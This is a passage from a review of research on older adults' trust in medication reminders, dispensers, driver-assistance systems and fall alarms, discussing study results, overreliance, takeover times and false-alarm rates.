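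Selective calling still spares people many useless interruptions, and Ho and colleagues recommend limiting reminders because each one adds to workload. *A study of medication-taking and unobtrusive, intelligent reminding* (Hayes, Cobbinah and colleagues, 2009) describes a related system, used by ten people aged 65 or older who lived alone, that chose an opportune moment for each reminder. But a call that comes only when something seems wrong needs to include the evidence that prompted it. The woman who was a minute early would have understood the call and known to ignore it if the message had included the time she last went to her medicines. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest letting the user see how the system assessed events.

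Clients who received reminders by telephone had to confirm each one by pressing 1 or 2. If the keypad was in the handset, they had to take the phone from their ear, remember which key to press, find it and then listen again, which many found annoying. They were generally more confident with the system's touch screen, which let them go at their own pace.

### An opened box and a swallowed tablet

Clients could also see the system's record of their behaviour. Krichbaum reports that they found this empowering and satisfying. According to Ho and colleagues, most still looked at the reports daily after several months, though nobody required it. A record of recent doses seems an obvious way to help someone with a weak memory.

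The sensor detected access to the container, which is only indirect evidence that anyone took a tablet. Several clients worked out that they could avoid the telephone call by going to the container on time and leaving the medicine there. Ho and colleagues say they had legitimate reasons for skipping the dose. One of these clients also used the report to check whether she had taken her pill. If she had only pretended to take it one evening, the report would still show that she had, and she might miss a dose she had meant to take later.

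She would then be trusting a machine's report that was based on her own earlier pretence. Knowing the report's average accuracy would not protect her, because the report could be right on almost every day of the month and wrong on the days when she opened the container for show. Relatives who read the same report would make the same mistake.

This also makes the trial's most encouraging result harder to interpret. Reminders may have become rarer because people were taking their medicines on time, or only because they had learned to open the container on time, and the number of calls doesn't show which.

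Two design changes would probably help. The system could report only what it observed, such as "container opened at 18:02", and leave the user to infer whether she took the tablet. It could also let her record that she is skipping a dose on purpose, which would remove the motive for pretending to take it. Neither change would have prevented a missed dose when someone opened the container meaning to take the tablet but was distracted by the doorbell.

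More recent dispensers release the tablets themselves, which is a step closer to the person taking them. *Stage-Wise IoT Solutions for Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), a review of connected devices, describes a four-week pilot by Peddisetti and colleagues in which 30 patients, with a mean age of 78, used a networked dispenser and a "smart cup". Adherence, the share of doses taken as prescribed, rose from 58% to 94%, and dispensing was 97% accurate. If that means three in a hundred dispensings went wrong, a person taking two doses a day would experience about two faults a month.

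On those figures, the dispenser is still worth using. The patients gained 36 correct doses in every hundred, so even if all three faults produced a wrong dose, each would have to do twelve times as much harm as a missed dose to cancel the benefit. That is unlikely for most medicines, but it may not be for a blood thinner or insulin. According to the review, trials of this kind are mostly small and short, and a dispenser's log still records nothing after the tablet leaves the machine.

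### When the schedule contradicts memory

A reminder can also conflict with what a person believes her schedule is. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) filmed such a conflict for *Who Should I Believe?*. Someone comes home and asks the family's healthcare robot to log a training session. The robot does so, then announces that it is 4 pm and time for medication, but the user remembers the medication being due at 5 pm. Online, 176 people each watched one of four versions of the scene and answered as if they were the user. Of these, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time and ten gave another answer.

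In two of the versions, the robot only stated the time. In the other two, it answered the user's doubts with details from its records, mentioning an iPad and the family's shared account. Wang and colleagues then asked participants what most likely caused the discrepancy. The last row of the table below leaves out the ten people who chose neither time.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
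| Blamed the user's own error | 50% | 22% |
| Blamed a change by someone else | 5% | 35% |
| Blamed the robot | 20% | 19% |
| Chose the robot's time | 73% | 63% |

The explanation clearly changed whom people blamed. Its effect on what they chose was not statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people overtrusted the robot whether or not it explained itself. But with 83 people in each group, the sample was too small to show whether the explanation affected their choices. The observed drop of 10.8 percentage points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a drop of about 25 points to a rise of about 3.

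There is also some reason to expect the explanation to have an effect, because participants' choices varied with whom they blamed. Among those who blamed the user's own error, 87% chose the robot's time, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who blamed another person. If blame drove these choices, moving 30% of participants from the first group to the last would reduce the share choosing the robot's time by about 16 points, which is close to the observed drop. So an explanation may well change behaviour when it gives people a reason to doubt the message. This one gave them no extra reason to doubt the robot itself, and the share who suspected a fault in it hardly changed.

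Making the robot more sociable did not significantly change people's choices either. This version greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and gestured as it spoke. Trust ratings were again a weak predictor of people's choices. On a scale from 0 to 7, people who chose the robot's time rated its performance at 4.7 and those who chose the remembered time rated it at 4.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

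Following the robot may not have been overtrust, because the scene doesn't establish which time was correct. A stored schedule is often more reliable than a person's memory of it, and taking a tablet an hour early is harmless for many medicines. The choice is harder to defend for the 16 people who blamed the robot and still obeyed it, though some of them may have reasoned that an hour hardly mattered. For the woman in the kitchen, the question is instead whether she has already taken the tablet.

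Participants also had a mean age of 41 and were judging a filmed scene. The disputed memory belonged to a fictional person, so none of them felt the conviction that comes with remembering something for oneself. An 80-year-old in her own home might hold to her memory more stubbornly, or she might defer to the system sooner if she had begun to worry about her memory. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

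Having a second person monitor the schedule carries its own risk. A daughter who can correct the schedule from another city can also mistype it, or change her mother's entry when she meant to set a reminder for herself. Wang and colleagues want controls on who can alter a household robot's settings, partly to prevent such accidents and partly because an abusive relative could use the same access to do harm. In such a case, an explanation like "Your daughter changed this time on Tuesday" is useful because it tells the user whom to call to check the change. The film's viewers had no one to call, and many of the alarm experiments similarly gave people no way to verify an alarm.

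### Mistakes made on the first day

In Ho's study, the experimenter caused the computer's errors, but at home many errors probably come from the person who sets up the device. Someone has to put in the batteries, set the clock, enter the alarm times and fill the compartments. If the user does this herself, her mistakes can make the reminders wrong.

Baby, Elba and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Based Usability of Medication Adherence Technologies Among Older Adults With Diverse Capabilities*, gave 96 people aged 61 to 95 a choice of 13 pill boxes with alarms, dispensers and connected devices. Each participant tried one to seven of them in a laboratory, with sweets and inert tablets in place of medicines and only the maker's instructions as a guide. On average they completed 75% of the tasks without help, and about 17% of tasks took more than one attempt. The easiest device, a connected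 dispenser, took under five minutes and had an unaided success rate of 86%, while one automatic dispenser took more than fifteen minutes.

People with higher cognitive scores completed more of the tasks alone. Baby and colleagues also cite an earlier test of a medication delivery device by Ligons and colleagues, who grouped older users by score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point screening test. Those with 24 points or more succeeded in 69% of cases, and those below 24 in 34.7%. *Advanced Drug Delivery Strategies in Geriatric Patients with Polypharmacy* describes a connected-device study by Fujita and colleagues (2026) that found operating errors among healthy older adults as well as people with Alzheimer's disease. Success depended partly on understanding spoken language and on prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so a spoken reminder helps people remember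 only if they can understand it.

These were first attempts, and practice would presumably help. But set-up errors are especially bad for calibration because they produce no visible failure. An alarm set for eight in the evening instead of eight in the morning will ring at the set time every day, which will make it seem reliable. The people in Sanchez's harvesting experiment lowered their trust after recent errors because they could see the errors happen. To find a wrong setting, someone has to compare it with the prescription, preferably someone other than the person who entered it.

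Medication packages filled by a pharmacy avoid part of the problem. *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) covers these packages among other solutions, drawing on 25 studies, 11 of them randomised trials. However, people who never sort their own tablets may get less practice at recognising them and so become less able to spot a wrong one. The studies lasted from ten days to 14 months. In the shorter ones, a fault that occurs once a month would often not occur, so the study could not show how users respond to it.

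A dispenser also does not necessarily relieve the relative who acts as second monitor. Ghanem, Baby and colleagues (2025), in *Compassion Fatigue, Satisfaction and Automated Medication Dispenser*, followed seven pairs of older people and family carers for three months after installing one. The carers' scores for the hassle of managing medicines did not change significantly, though with seven pairs only a very large change would have been statistically significant.

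### A check that does not come from the device

A record of doses is most useful as a check when it can't go wrong for the same reason as the reminder. The Honeywell report didn't meet this condition because it relied on the same sensor as the calls. Counting the remaining tablets avoids this problem. If a client opens the container but takes nothing, the log shows a dose, but the tablet is still there.

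Counting tablets is the simplest way to use this evidence. Suppose a woman takes one tablet each evening from a pack of 28. Before her dose on the tenth evening there should be 19 left. If she finds 18, she has probably taken tonight's tablet already. But the number of tablets left reflects every earlier slip as well:

$$\text{tablets left} - \text{tablets expected} = \text{doses missed} - \text{extra doses}.$$

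If she took two tablets by mistake on the fourth evening, she will find 18 on the tenth evening even though tonight's dose is still due, and she may skip it. If she misses a dose and then takes a double dose, the count will look correct. She must also know the date, remember when she started the pack and subtract correctly, which is a lot to ask of someone with mild cognitive impairment. Basapur, Gellman and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*, describe both manual pill-counting and dosing by carers as prone to error. They have a stake in the question because some of them work for a company that makes a dispensing system, but the arithmetic supports their claim about counting. They also regard many existing reminder apps, smart caps and dispensers as unsuitable for people with cognitive impairment.

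A box with one compartment for each dose also shows whether she has taken a tablet, without any arithmetic. A mistake one evening doesn't affect the compartments for later evenings. When the reminder comes, she looks at tonight's compartment and takes the tablet if it is there. She doesn't have to judge how reliable the reminder is, because a false one only makes her look at an empty compartment. The box also determines how much she takes, so the device only has to get the time right.

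Checking the compartment works only if all the tablets come from the box. The woman in the kitchen took hers straight from the packet, so a full compartment at eight o'clock would have wrongly indicated that she should take another. Whoever fills the box each week should therefore take the packets away, or at least put them out of easy reach. That person can also look for leftover tablets before refilling the box. If a tablet is still in Thursday's compartment but the log shows a dose on Thursday, there has been an error that neither the device nor its user could have reported. It is too late to correct that dose, but the error is a reason to stop trusting the log.

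## Driver assistance and self-driving cars

Someone who doubts a medication reminder can take a minute to look in the pill box, but a driver has far less time to check on an automated car, which covers about 27 metres every second at 60 miles an hour. To stay safe, an older driver therefore needs both calibrated trust and reactions quick enough to step in when the car fails.

### Watching the road or waiting for a request

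The engineering body SAE International grades cars from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 1, a system controls either the speed or the steering. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a set distance from the car in front. A Level 2 car controls both speed and steering. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* explains that the driver of a Level 2 car must still watch for hazards and resume control whenever the road or the system's limits require it. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions. Its driver may read or watch a film but has to take over on request. A driverless taxi needs nobody to take over, so its passenger mainly has to decide whether to use it.

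A Level 2 car can fail without warning. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, describe lane-keeping systems that may follow the painted lines into a lane closed off with cones, and cruise control that may not detect a stationary car. At Level 3, the car is supposed to detect its own limits and alert the driver, who must then take over promptly. Older drivers may find it hard to keep watching with little to do at Level 2, or to take over midway at Level 3.

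### What older drivers say in surveys

Self-driving cars seem to worry older people more than younger ones. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* cites American surveys in which 41% of older adults and 21% of younger ones said they would be very concerned about riding in a fully self-driving car if no other kind were available. In 2016, 56% of older adults and 41% of younger ones wanted no self-driving at all. Yet older people in the medication and cockpit experiments relied too much on faulty automation, and some driving studies have found that older people trust imperfect assistance more than younger people do.

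Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) surveyed older Australians about driver assistance systems that many already had in their cars. *In ADAS we trust* (Attuquayefio, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) describes the 1,330 respondents, who were aged 60 to 98 and came mostly through a seniors' organisation's newsletter and Facebook page. Three quarters were men, and 90% rated their own driving as good or excellent. *Assessment of the application of technology acceptance measures to older drivers' acceptance* (Hansen, Kiely and colleagues, 2025) reports overwhelmingly positive attitudes to driver assistance but low trust in it among 1,008 of these drivers, whose mean age was 72. They worried about privacy, safety and system failures.

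Attuquayefio and colleagues report that respondents felt comfortable using driver assistance systems but disagreed about whether the systems were trustworthy and reliable. "Low trust" here seems to mean divided opinion more than rejection. Respondents were generally uncomfortable with self-driving cars.

Trust also did not predict use in the expected way. *Gender and Age Differences in Acceptance of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Hansen, Kiely and colleagues, 2023) reports that women in the survey trusted the systems more than men did but were less likely to use them. A later analysis, *Predicting Use of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems in Older Drivers* (Hansen, Kiely and colleagues, 2024), compared 790 people who used the assistance in their cars with 32 who had it but did not use it. Positive attitudes were associated with more use, and trust with slightly less. The paper concludes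 that older drivers need to trust the systems to use them, but its finding on trust does not support this.

The negative result may also be weak evidence, because there were only 32 non-users. "Use" is an odd measure for some of these systems. Emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, so a driver may rely on it even if it has never activated. The most common reason respondents gave for not using a feature was that they had never triggered it.

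Biassoni and Gnerre (2024), in *Understanding Elderly Drivers’ Perception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, reviewed 20 studies of drivers aged 60 and over, excluding people with dementia. Older drivers generally preferred information and warnings to systems that take control. They liked blind-spot monitors, and they accepted automatic braking more readily than automatic steering, although some distrusted both. In one study, more than half of the older participants pressed the brake themselves even though the car had already begun to brake. These drivers were cautious rather than complacent, which does little harm if the automatic braking would have worked anyway.

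### Trust after a failure

Surveys about self-driving cars in general can't show whether people would adjust their trust to a particular car's performance. In an experiment reported in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, 86 younger adults with a mean age of 28 and 52 adults aged 65 to 87 each read eight short stories about self-driving cars. After each story, they rated how much they would trust the car on a scale from 1 to 7. The stories varied in whether the car succeeded, how risky the trip was and whether the driver had a physical impairment. In one, a woman with a broken foot is going home from the pharmacy when her car fails to detect a small cone marking a closed road. The car hits some cones and parks itself, and she has to call her husband.

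Average trust did not reliably differ between the age groups (p = 0.16; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six). Younger adults lowered their trust more than older adults did when the car failed (p = 0.027), which fits the slower adjustment Sanchez found with the harvesting vehicle. But the effect was modest, and the two groups' ratings of the failed cars did not reliably differ.

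The car's failure reduced readers' trust in it when the driver in the story had an impairment, but not when she was fit. The researchers suspect that readers expected a fit driver to cope with the failure. If so, readers saw the driver as the car's backup, and their trust in an unreliable car depended on how well they thought she could cope. An older person deciding how much to trust her own car would need to be as realistic about her own driving ability.

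*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* reports an experiment in which 19 people aged 18 to 40 and 17 aged 65 or over watched videos of a car approaching an empty parking space that they were supposed to cross. A light bar in the car's windscreen showed either a steady light, meaning the car was driving itself, or a sweeping light, meaning it would give way. The lights matched the car's movements in the first 18 trials, but not in six of the next 18. In those six, the car might turn into the space without showing the sweeping light, or show it and then drive straight past.

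Over the whole experiment, older participants rated their trust at an average of 5.17 out of 7 and younger participants at 4.29. These averages include ratings from before any malfunction, so they do not measure how people respond to errors. After the malfunctions, trust fell in both groups by amounts that did not reliably differ, but ratings of how useful the lights were fell more among younger participants. The two groups had scored almost identically on a short questionnaire about trusting automation in general, so a general readiness to trust machines probably does not explain the gap in average trust.

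### Older drivers on real roads

How people use a car over several weeks is better evidence of reliance than any of these ratings. In *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, Antin, Klauer and colleagues compared 14 drivers aged 70 to 79, who had Level 2 cars for six weeks, with 82 drivers aged 25 to 54, who had them for four weeks. None of the older drivers used the Level 2 functions for more than three hours in total, so the researchers compared only the first three hours of use.

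The older drivers looked away from the road less often and for shorter periods, and they were less likely to do something else while the automation was on. However, they exceeded the speed limit more often with it on than when it was available but off. They may have felt protected, but people also tend to switch such systems on where traffic flows freely, and default settings may have contributed. The age comparison is also weaker because the younger group commuted around Washington, DC, while the older group lived in a more rural part of Virginia.

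Antin and colleagues report that in weekly telephone surveys from the same project, these older drivers' trust in the assistance systems started high and stayed high. The drivers still made little use of Level 2, perhaps because they made few long trips.

The Virginia study's three hours were also too short to show how drivers behave once the automation becomes routine. Among drivers in general, the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* found Level 2 automation in use more than 70% of the time. After six weeks of familiarisation, drivers paid less attention to driving when it was on, at least on easy roads. Older people who use the automation every day may well become less attentive too.

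Older drivers can supervise a partly automated car more carefully than younger drivers and still respond less well to hazards. *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024) compared 42 older drivers (mean age 65.5) with 40 younger drivers (mean age 37) in a simulated, partly automated car, with hazards after about 8 and 39 minutes. The older drivers used adaptive cruise control less, spent less time looking at other tasks and were less drowsy, but they took over more slowly and steered less steadily. Overreliance alone does not explain their slower takeovers, because they relied on the car less by these measures.

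### Taking back control

The age difference in takeovers depends heavily on what the driver was doing beforehand. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, tested 37 younger drivers (aged 20 to 35) and 39 older drivers (aged 60 to 81) in a simulator. The car drove itself for a minute, then detected a stationary car ahead and gave the driver 20 seconds to take over. During that minute, participants either watched the road or read aloud from a tablet placed to one side. The table shows average times.

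| | Younger, watching | Older, watching | Younger, reading | Older, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First steering or pedal input | 2.60 s | 2.35 s | 3.10 s | 4.47 s |
| Signal for lane change | 6.58 s | 6.56 s | 7.41 s | 10.09 s |
| Time to spare on clearing the obstacle | 10.53 s | 11.96 s | 10.14 s | 8.68 s |

Older drivers who had been watching the road responded as quickly as younger ones. Reading delayed older drivers' first input by about two seconds and younger drivers' by half a second. Older drivers steered less steadily whether or not they had been reading, varying by 8.5 degrees compared with 5.2 for younger drivers. Nobody crashed, and the only close call involved an older driver who had been reading.

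On these figures, a Level 3 car disadvantages older drivers mainly when they stop watching the road, as it allows them to do. But one minute of automation is too short for boredom to set in, so the good results for drivers who kept watching may not apply to an hour on the motorway. And because the car gave a correct warning every time, the experiment measured how well people comply with a request, not whether they would notice a failure the car missed.

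Other studies disagree about whether older drivers are slower to take over. Li and colleagues list several that found no age difference in takeover time, but point out that participants in those studies usually had no side task or could put it down. In one, by Clark and Feng, older drivers became more absorbed in their side tasks than younger ones, contrary to the later findings. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the literature, with averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and notes that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. A figure from one simulator is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much warning an older driver needs.

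Cognitive impairment could matter more than age, but the evidence is limited. In *Conditionally Automated Vehicle Driving Performance Across Different Cognitive Groups*, Hajian, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested ten older adults with normal cognition, ten who felt that their cognition had declined, and seven with mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia. Each received four takeover requests in a ten-minute simulated drive. The groups did not reliably differ, but the experiment could easily have missed a dangerous difference because it had so few participants and because four requests in ten minutes would keep most people alert.

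There is some reason to expect a difference, since *Highly automated driving* found working memory to be the key determinant of whether drivers took over without a collision, but in the taxi and targeting experiments it did little to protect people from bad advice. The findings are compatible because a driver who receives a correct takeover request has to work out the traffic situation quickly, which good working memory helps her do, but does not have to judge whether to believe the request.

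### How distrust and overreliance can coexist

Surveys of trust in driving automation include people who would never switch it on, while overreliance can only be studied in people who use it. Suppose 70 of 100 older drivers avoid a system and rate their trust in it at 2 out of 5, while the other 30 use it daily and rate it at 4. The average rating is 2.6, which suggests low trust, but all 30 users could still be watching the road too little.

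People who use partially automated cars report high trust in them. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) surveyed drivers of various ages who used these cars and found an average rating of 4.41 out of 5 for trust in the car to keep its speed and distance. In another survey of regular users, *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust*, people switched the automation off mainly because they did not trust it or because driving was fun. Those who trusted it more did more non-driving tasks at the wheel. If distrustful drivers switch the system off, the remaining users will be the more trusting ones.

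Laboratory experiments remove the choice of whether to use a system. Participants in Ho's medication study had to use the computer, whereas a wary driver can leave lane keeping off for years. An experiment may therefore reveal overreliance in people who would never have bought the device. The same person can also distrust driverless cars while relying without a second thought on the cruise control she has used for a decade.

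Experience usually increases trust. Biassoni and Gnerre report that older people who had used driver assistance trusted new systems more than those who had not. But a first drive can also put people off. *Using automated vehicle technologies with older adults* reports that most of the older Australian participants were positive after a 6-km test drive in a partly automated car, although individual reactions diverged. None of these studies followed the same older drivers from early doubts to daily use and then tested them with a failure. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that wary people become complacent once they adopt a system.

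### Training, cameras and warnings

Most drivers in the UNSW survey had learned to use their systems from the manual or the dealer, neither of which is ideal. Zhang and colleagues examined manuals from 12 carmakers and found that the same function had different names and worked at different speeds. The minimum speed for adaptive cruise control, for instance, ranged from 25 to 45 miles an hour. A driver who changes cars may expect the new system to work like the old one.

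They then gave 36 middle-aged and older drivers, none of whom had used such systems, one of three kinds of training: the manuals, a short illustrated guide on a tablet, or practice in a simulator with eight situations that the systems handle badly. Within a week, each participant took a quiz and drove a real car for about 37 minutes, mostly on highways, with an experimenter aboard.

Quiz scores rose in all three groups and mostly stayed up. On multiple-choice questions, the tablet group gained 18 percentage points more than the manual group immediately after training, but this advantage was no longer statistically reliable after the drive. The tablet group also switched on lane keeping and cruise control about 1.4 times as often as the manual group. The manual group used cruise control for longer periods as the drive went on, but the tablet group did not. Simulator practice was no better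 than the tablet.

The analysis found no sign that older people gained more from such training, although the abstract recommends it "particularly for senior drivers". More frequent use is not necessarily safer, and the study did not test whether anyone would notice a failure. Older drivers left lane keeping on for 36 seconds longer at a time and cruise control for 45 seconds longer. They also tended to switch the systems on less often, so their total use may have been similar, and the longer periods of use do not necessarily indicate overreliance.

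Drivers may forget even good training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered on the road. In *Examining Senior Drivers’ Attitudes Toward Advanced Driver Assistance Systems After Naturalistic Exposure* (Liang, Lau and colleagues, 2020), 18 older people received one and a half to three hours of individual instruction, including a demonstration drive, which is far more than a dealer usually offers. After six weeks with the cars, they still wanted in-depth training and manuals written for older drivers.

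A camera that tracks the driver's eyes could provide a second check on attention during the drive. IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by car insurers, found that drivers in general paid less attention to the road when using partial automation, and therefore argues for monitoring. The benefit is less certain for older drivers. The Virginia group already looked away less than younger drivers, so a camera would seldom have warned them. In the long simulator drive, older participants fixed their gaze for longer and moved their eyes less. A camera might classify such a driver as attentive even if she was slow to notice a cyclist at the edge of the scene. Cameras seem more promising for older people who use the automation daily and have begun to look away from the road.

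Longer warnings have more direct support. In Clark and Feng's experiment, as Li and colleagues describe it, older drivers responded faster when the warning was 7.5 seconds instead of 4.5, but younger drivers did not. A longer warning would also leave drivers more time after they first touch the controls. If drivers who had been reading took as long to respond to a seven-second warning as they did to the 20-second one, an older driver would have 2.5 seconds left and a younger one 3.9, compared with 15.5 and 16.9 seconds with the 20-second warning. People react faster when they have less time, but in an earlier study they also drove worse.

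A warning can also escalate. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator in which a voice asked the driver to take over within 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five, and the car stopped if the driver did nothing. The participants were waking from sleep, so the experiment does not show how much such a sequence would help older drivers. Stopping the car provides a safeguard when the driver fails to respond, although a stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard.

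Both approaches require the car to detect the problem early. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour must detect a stationary car from more than half a kilometre away to give the driver 20 seconds' notice. A Level 2 system that follows painted lines into a closed lane may not detect the closure at all, and then the driver has to notice the cones herself.

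## Fall alarms and home monitoring that go unused

An older person who has fallen and can't get up may have hours to press an alarm button, whereas a driver who has relied too much on a car may have only seconds to correct the mistake. Even so, the person who has fallen often doesn't press the button. Undertrust is part of the reason, though probably a smaller part than it first appears.

Lying on the floor for an hour or more after a fall, which researchers call a "long lie", can cause harm beyond the fall itself. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, list pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia and pneumonia among the complications.

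### Buttons, detectors and room sensors

The simplest alarm is a button on a neck cord or wristband, or a pull cord or bell on the wall. The user has to recognise that she needs help, reach the button and press it hard enough, so an unconscious person cannot use it. A wearable detector removes those steps. Its accelerometer measures sudden changes in movement, and the detector raises an alarm when the pattern resembles a fall. The user doesn't have to wear or charge a room sensor, such as a ceiling camera or a pressure-sensitive floor, but it covers only the room it is in. Chaudhuri (2015), in *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Fall Detection Device*, adds that people often find cameras too intrusive and that pressure sensors cannot distinguish one person from another.

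The call may go to a relative, a call centre or a local care team. *It is very convenient when it works* (Svärdh, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 older people and 26 home-care workers in Sweden, where pressing the button opens a voice connection. In some municipalities, a company in a distant city answers, then looks for local staff to accept the alarm. A short-staffed team may refuse, and the company then has to try someone else, so people who rely on the button also rely on the company and the local staff.

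Few older people in England wore such an alarm in 2006–07. *Older people's use of personal fall alarms* reports that 5.8% of 3,091 people over 65 used one, as did 19.2% of women aged 85 and over.

### Alarms that nobody pressed

Fleming and Brayne followed 110 people aged 91 to 105, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, 265 times in all. In 143 of these falls the person was alone and could not get up without help, and in 141 of those cases there was an alarm of some kind. In 113 of the 141 (80%), the person did not use it to call for help.

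This figure is the share of falls in which an alarm went unused, but Chaudhuri reports it as the share of older adults wearing a personal alarm who did not use it. Of the 141 falls, 66 happened in care homes or hospitals, where the alarm was usually a bell in the room. The correction changes little, because the share was 78% in ordinary homes, where most alarms were personal ones such as pendants. It was 59% in sheltered housing.

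People who used the alarm seldom lay on the floor for long. Of the 28 falls in which someone called, one clearly led to a long lie and a second may have. In the clear case, a care-home resident took over an hour to crawl round her bed to the bell. Of the 113 falls in which nobody called, 37 led to a long lie. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of calling, since people who are badly hurt or confused are less able to call and may also be harder to help.

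Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long lie (an hour or more on the floor after a fall). Of the 24 people who fell and had severe impairment, 13 had at least one long lie, compared with 7 of the other 42 who fell. Persuading the impaired group to trust the alarm more might not have helped. One confused woman thought she had set off her alarm, but she hadn't. A home-care worker told Svärdh and colleagues about a Swedish woman who said she had called for help several times and nobody had come. Her button was too stiff for her to press, so it seemed to her that the service was ignoring her.

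Fleming and Brayne also quote a dozen comments from participants and relatives, which show the range of attitudes but not how common each was. Only two express doubt about how the alarm would perform. One woman fell on the pavement outside her flat and didn't try her pendant because she assumed it wouldn't work in the street. Another refused a personal alarm because, her daughter said, she thought it would keep going off by mistake, and she often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off for fear of pulling the alarm cord instead.

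The other comments have little to do with trust in the device. One person kept the pendant on the back of a chair and felt no need to wear it yet. Another put it on the bedside table before undressing, then fell and lay out of reach of it until a newspaper arrived the next morning. Some people wore the alarm but wanted to get up by themselves, and one woman did not use it because she feared being taken into hospital. One man did press his pendant, but a power cut the day before had disabled it.

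### Detectors outside the laboratory

An automatic detector could help people who can't press a button, and Fleming and Brayne suggest one for those with severe cognitive impairment. These detectors do very well in laboratories. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review from November 2026, lists recent prototypes with 95% to 100% accuracy on simulated falls. *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* reports only two false alarms in 80 scripted activities, but notes that such trials can't give a rate of false alarms per hour, which anyone living with the sensor would need to know.

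Field studies can measure how well fall detectors work in daily use. *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* (2015) used 15,500 hours of accelerometer data from 16 older people. Chaudhuri gave 18 older adults a wearable detector for up to four months, and ten left the study early. For *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (2026), Kamo, Oyama and colleagues put depth cameras on the ceilings of seven residents' rooms in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. Two researchers then reviewed the video to find every fall.

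| Study | Real falls detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* | 12 of 15 | about 760 | about 2% |
| Chaudhuri | 1 | 84 | 1% |
| Kamo and colleagues | 39 of 74 | 47 | 45% |

A change to the data analysis halved the false alarms in the first study, to one every 40 hours. That is still almost three a week for someone who wears the sensor 16 hours a day. The Japanese camera missed nearly half of the 74 falls, although an updated version caught 23 of 34. Staff had recorded only 21 of the 74, so the camera detected at least 18 falls that staff had not recorded.

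Smartwatches may be easier to accept, but the evidence on them is thin. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that combined a watch with a phone worn on the hip. Its training data came from students falling onto a mattress. Eight people aged 60 to 92 used it at home for three hours a day over three days. Four averaged between 15 and 21 false alarms a day. The other four used a version retrained on feedback from earlier users and averaged between two and four. At that lower rate, someone who wore the device for 15 waking hours would still have about 14 false alarms a day. Seven of the eight also found it inconvenient to carry a phone at the hip.

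People may also wear a detector only some of the time. *Implementation difficulties and solutions for a smart-clothes assisted home nursing care program* describes a sensor vest for older people with dementia or a recent hip fracture. Seven of them didn't wear it at night, and five of those still refused after a nurse explained why it mattered. Eight people pressed its emergency button by accident, which produced 36 needless calls.

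*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* finds no confirmed reduction in falls or injuries from detection systems in hospitals and care homes. Because these systems respond after a fall, the time a person spends on the floor would be a fairer measure of whether they help.

### Why most alarms are false

The Japanese camera detected a smaller share of falls than the accelerometer did, yet its alarms were far more often real. Its false alarms were not especially rare, at about 1.3 a week per room. The difference is that the residents fell about twice a week. If someone has $r$ falls a year, of which the detector catches a share $s$, and the detector also gives $a$ false alarms a year, then

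$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{sr}{sr + a}.$$

If a woman falls once a year, and her detector catches 95% of falls and gives one false alarm a week, the share of its alarms that are real is $0.95/(0.95 + 52)$, or 1.8%. Catching every fall would raise the share only to 1.9%, while cutting false alarms to one a month would raise it to 7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could give only about one false alarm a year. If she fell once a month instead, 18% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

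The wearer gets about 53 alarms a year and knows immediately that nearly all of them are false. She may well take the device off, since it interrupts her about once a week, perhaps in front of visitors, to detect a fall that may not happen that year.

Her daughter can't tell a false alarm from a real one without checking. There is about a 70% chance that the first 20 calls will all be false. By then she may finish her meeting before ringing back. A call centre with 1,000 such clients would receive about 145 alarms a day, two or three of them real. As *Surface Electromyography Combined with Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Neuromuscular Falls* points out, the benefit depends on staff taking every alarm seriously despite the false ones.

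Ignoring an alarm can be a mistake even for someone who is well calibrated and correctly believes it is probably false. With these figures, it is worth responding to every alarm as long as a missed fall is more than about 55 times as bad as a wasted check. A missed fall is easily that much worse than a two-minute phone call, but it may not be that much worse than a two-hour drive. It therefore makes sense for the daughter to ring first and to travel, or send a neighbour, only if nobody answers.

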